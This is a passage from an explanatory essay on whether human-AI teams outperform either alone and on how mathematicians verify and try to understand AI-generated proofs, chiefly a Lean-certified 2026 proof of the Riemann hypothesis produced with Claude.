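If the AI is right 95 times out of 100, the same change raises the number of correct decisions from 88 to about 92. Explanations now appear to help, but people would get 95 right by always accepting the advice. This matches the earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues discuss, which found that explanations helped only when the AI alone did better than both the person and the team.

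Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (team's average − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

with a correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to improve on both. When the AI was better, people tended to make its results worse.

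The same pattern has persisted with language models and other generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, published a new analysis covering 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier one:

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

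The confidence intervals of the two analyses overlap in both rows, so the changes may be due to chance. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis included a test of the AI alone, and the results varied widely between experiments. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

In the new analysis, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). That gain is relative to people working alone, so it need not contradict Bansal and colleagues. An explanation that only made people accept more advice would produce such a gain whenever the AI was better than they were. The paper reports no similar link between explanations and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The analysis also doesn't show that explanations caused the gain, because the experiments with explanations may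 have differed from the rest in other ways.

Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with better results on both comparisons, although the evidence was modest for the comparison with the stronger of the two working alone (p = 0.031). To divide a task well, people need to know which parts the AI does badly. They can learn this by comparing many of its answers with the correct ones, but may not learn it from the reason for a single answer.

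## Computer-checked proofs and the work of understanding them

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes determine whether an AI's answer is right, because it can check a complete proof even if no one understands it. AI models proved several famous conjectures in the autumn of 2026, the best known being the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians knew within a day that its proof was correct, but they are still working out why it works.

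### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and every step of a proof. A small part of it, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms of logic and from earlier results. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. The kernel does not check whether a step is natural, useful or needed.

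A reader still has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. They write that for every number N there is a larger number p such that p *or* p + 2 is prime. The "or" should have been "and". Lean would accept a proof of this statement, but the proof would only show that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid already knew.

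Experts wrote the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before there was a proof to check. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(s), whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added the function's theory and the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1, where ζ has no value, because a function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib gives ζ(1) an arbitrary value.

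### Seventeen million lines

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November 2026, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). On 20 November he released it as 175,187 Lean files totaling about 17 million lines, without a written version. The proof also establishes the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Alpöge said a written version would be unreadable and more than 250,000 pages long. WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that he later called this number a joke and admitted that the Lean code contained a lot of obvious garbage, though it compiled.

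The next day, in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain the language and its library certified the proof. They answered four questions that Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, had posted on 12 November for any proof that an AI writes in Lean:

1. Is the formal statement right? It was Mathlib's own, which experts had already vetted.
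2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. Does it prove that statement and not a similar one? Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found no difference.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several independent ones accepted it.

Lean also lets an author assume a step without proving it, so the checkers had to rule this out. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent kernels checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

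Checking by hand is much slower. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the argument.

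Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the rewritten proof passed every check, including those by six kernels. Sernau's team also made a version for people to read, which has 300,000 lines, so the shorter proof is evidently not the easier one for a person to follow.

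### What people can explain so far

Mathematicians can already explain the outline of the argument. It measures how far the primes stray from their expected pattern. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, uses this quantity:

G(y) = Σ Λ(n) × (y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

The sum runs over all n up to y, and γ is about 0.577. The sum is the contribution from the primes, and the other terms subtract the expected contribution. At y = 10 million the sum is about 145 million. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, G is at most about 150.

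The proof then goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that ζ had a zero with a real part above 1/2, such as 0.75. G would then swing up and down, and the swings would grow like y^0.75.
2. A combination of such sums stays below a limit only slightly larger than √y, throughout long stretches that can start as late as one likes.
3. The swings would eventually break this limit, so the zero cannot exist. An upper limit is enough, because the swings go up as well as down.
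4. ζ has a symmetry that pairs any zero on one side of 1/2 with a zero on the other. With none on the right, there are none on the left either, apart from −2, −4 and so on.

Number theorists know the tools for every step except the second, which contains nearly all the difficulty.

Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published a six-page note on 2 December called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which she wrote with help from ChatGPT. As MeteoWeb describes it, she samples a weighted sum over primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, and multiplies the value at j⁴ by 4j³. That weight is close to the distance to the next fourth power, so the result behaves like an average over all numbers. Holtz proves that the Riemann hypothesis follows if this average grows no faster than a certain rate. She does not prove that it grows that slowly, and for that proof the reader has to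 go back to the Lean code.

The idea behind the second step comes from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov, who settled a similar question in a simpler setting. To bound the number of solutions of an equation, one can build a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if each solution is a root repeated ten times, the equation has at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated roots by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found a substitute in a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. The transformations are theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. For primes up to a million, the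 chain has about a thousand transformations.

A reader who knows this much could explain to a colleague what the proof is meant to do, but could not reconstruct it. Rubinstein, a number theorist at Waterloo, has written a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from the inequality in step 2, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it fully proves.

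A team in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević produced what seems to be the first written account of the whole proof. Slijepčević told srednja.hr (*Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*) that at least ten summaries had appeared within 24 hours of the release, but they covered only the top 15–20% of the argument. The rest was the construction of the "theta tower". Several dozen AI agents took four days to work through it, and mathematicians gave them hundreds of prompts to keep them on track. In some of the key steps, the team recognised results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, although neither was named in the code. Accounts of the proof now run from 500 to 1,000 pages. Slijepčević thinks a professional could check all of it by hand, but would probably need several years.

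The certificate does not cover these accounts. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's earlier result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof published with it. A written account of the Riemann proof could also be plausible without matching the Lean proof, especially if a language model wrote much of the account. But a doubtful reader can compare any passage with the code or check whether the written argument holds. Nobody could check the commentators' reasons for AlphaGo's moves in either way.

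Even a faithful account would leave out how Claude arrived at the proof. The code contains the chain of theta lifts but not the failed attempts, or whatever led Claude to a chain of that length. Alpöge can describe the parts he steered, but for the parts Claude worked out, he relied partly on a machine-written summary, and he warned that his description "might make zero sense".

### Two results that specialists worked through

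In other cases people caught up quickly. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a paper about two problems in computer science. The first, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The second is to find the shortest route between every pair of n places. Standard methods take about n² steps for the first and about n³ for the second. Many researchers assumed that no method could lower these exponents, and argued from this that other problems were hard too. The paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

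For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent would save less than 2% of the steps, even if each step took no longer than before. The result therefore matters for what it refutes and the idea behind it, and a proof that nobody could follow would have supplied only the refutation. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note that she and Alman then simplified and strengthened it. Strengthening a theorem usually requires knowing which steps in its proof limit it, so this is better evidence of understanding than a correct summary would be. A shorter proof is weaker evidence on its own, since Claude also helped to shorten the Riemann proof.

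The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is about how often a computer has to read its input. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved it with a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, reported on his blog that the proof had a Lean certificate and that human experts had gone through and understood it.

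All three proofs came from Anthropic's models, so the difference can't simply be that AI proofs are unreadable. Terence Tao has suggested ranking such results by how "digested" they are, and Torres reports that Tao put the Riemann proof at the least digested end, among those that exist only in Lean. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know all of that, so few could follow the proof even if a person had written it.

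### Why a proof differs from a move

*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. Both were surprising, but a proof contains its own justification, which a move lacks unless a player can work out every reply to it. An engineer who followed AlphaGo's search to its end found only the value network's ratings, which nobody could justify further, whereas someone who follows the Riemann proof to its end finds definitions and three axioms.

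KataGo misjudged large rings for years while beating everyone, because a program can win almost every game with a rule that is only almost right. A proof checker, however, rejects a proof with even one bad case. The program that finds a proof may therefore be as unreliable as LoGos was when it explained its Go moves, but the theorem is still certain once the proof has been checked.

Like move 37, the proof gives no contrastive reason. A mathematician who has tried other approaches wants to know why this one works where the others failed, and a list of valid steps does not explain that. The comparison with Stepanov begins to explain it. Earlier attempts lacked a substitute for repeated roots, and the comparison shows where the new proof gets one.

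### Whether a proof nobody can summarise is progress

The geometer William Thurston took up this dispute in a 1994 essay, *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He argued that the purpose of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of it. One of his examples was the four colour theorem, the result that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a long computer calculation, which led to an argument about their proof. Thurston thought people objected mainly because they wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and that doubts about the result had little to do with it.

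Thurston's other evidence came from his own career and involved no computers. It showed that correct proofs can leave a subject with fewer people who understand it. Early on, he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, most other mathematicians had left the subject. Thurston blamed this partly on his papers, which gave the proofs but conveyed little of how he thought. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching people his way of seeing them, and the field grew.

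Several mathematicians have responded to the Riemann proof in this spirit. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who thought the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED that people who understood it might build new areas of mathematics on it or make the next conjectures. ENTER.CO also reports a protest by the Association for Human Mathematics, which disputes that such work advances the discipline. Other researchers dismissed the protest as an attempt to protect the profession's own interests.

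The association's position is hard to defend, because people can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Large parts of number theory, and some results in computing, depended on the generalized hypothesis. For example, Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers checks a number n against a series of small numbers, and Eric Bach proved in 1990 that if the hypothesis is true, the series can stop at 2(log n)². For a 100-digit number, that means at most about 106,000 trials. Since 2002, computer scientists have had a slower test that doesn't depend on the hypothesis. Miller's test became a proven method too on 21 November 2026, and people could rely on it without knowing what a theta lift is.

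Thurston's argument survives this, since he never denied that true theorems are useful. It bears instead on the hope that a proof will bring new mathematics. Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new link between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The theta tower may be that, but it will count as new mathematics in Tao's sense only if people can use it elsewhere. Several elegant partial proofs of the hypothesis each have a gap, and Slijepčević thinks an idea buried in the long proof might close one of them. He says mathematicians agree that the present proof does not show why the hypothesis is true.

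Understanding these proofs takes time from people who have many others to read. The Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that AI had solved hundreds of long-standing problems since September, leaving mathematicians with thousands of pages to go through. They will give their attention to the Riemann hypothesis, but may never read the proof of a lesser theorem that a computer has certified.

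### Asking authors to explain their work

Some institutions now ask authors to show their understanding separately from the paper. In June 2026, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, more than a dozen researchers from 15 universities called for safeguards on transparency, attribution and peer review. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further for its 2027 edition. Its committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but they can submit at most five papers. Submissions are public, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Despite the limit, the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 submissions in November, while the two previous editions drew about 800.

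A video is a modest test of an author's understanding, because the author can rehearse a summary that a language model wrote. But it shows who is making the claim, and colleagues who watch it can ask that person questions.

In November 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed on his blog a hiring proposal from a group of theory faculty. They urged committees to consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to ask questions that test how well the candidate understands them. An interviewer can ask what goes wrong if one of a theorem's assumptions is dropped, or why an easier method fails. The answers are hard to prepare in advance, and the interviewer can check them, unlike explanations of a quiet move in Go.
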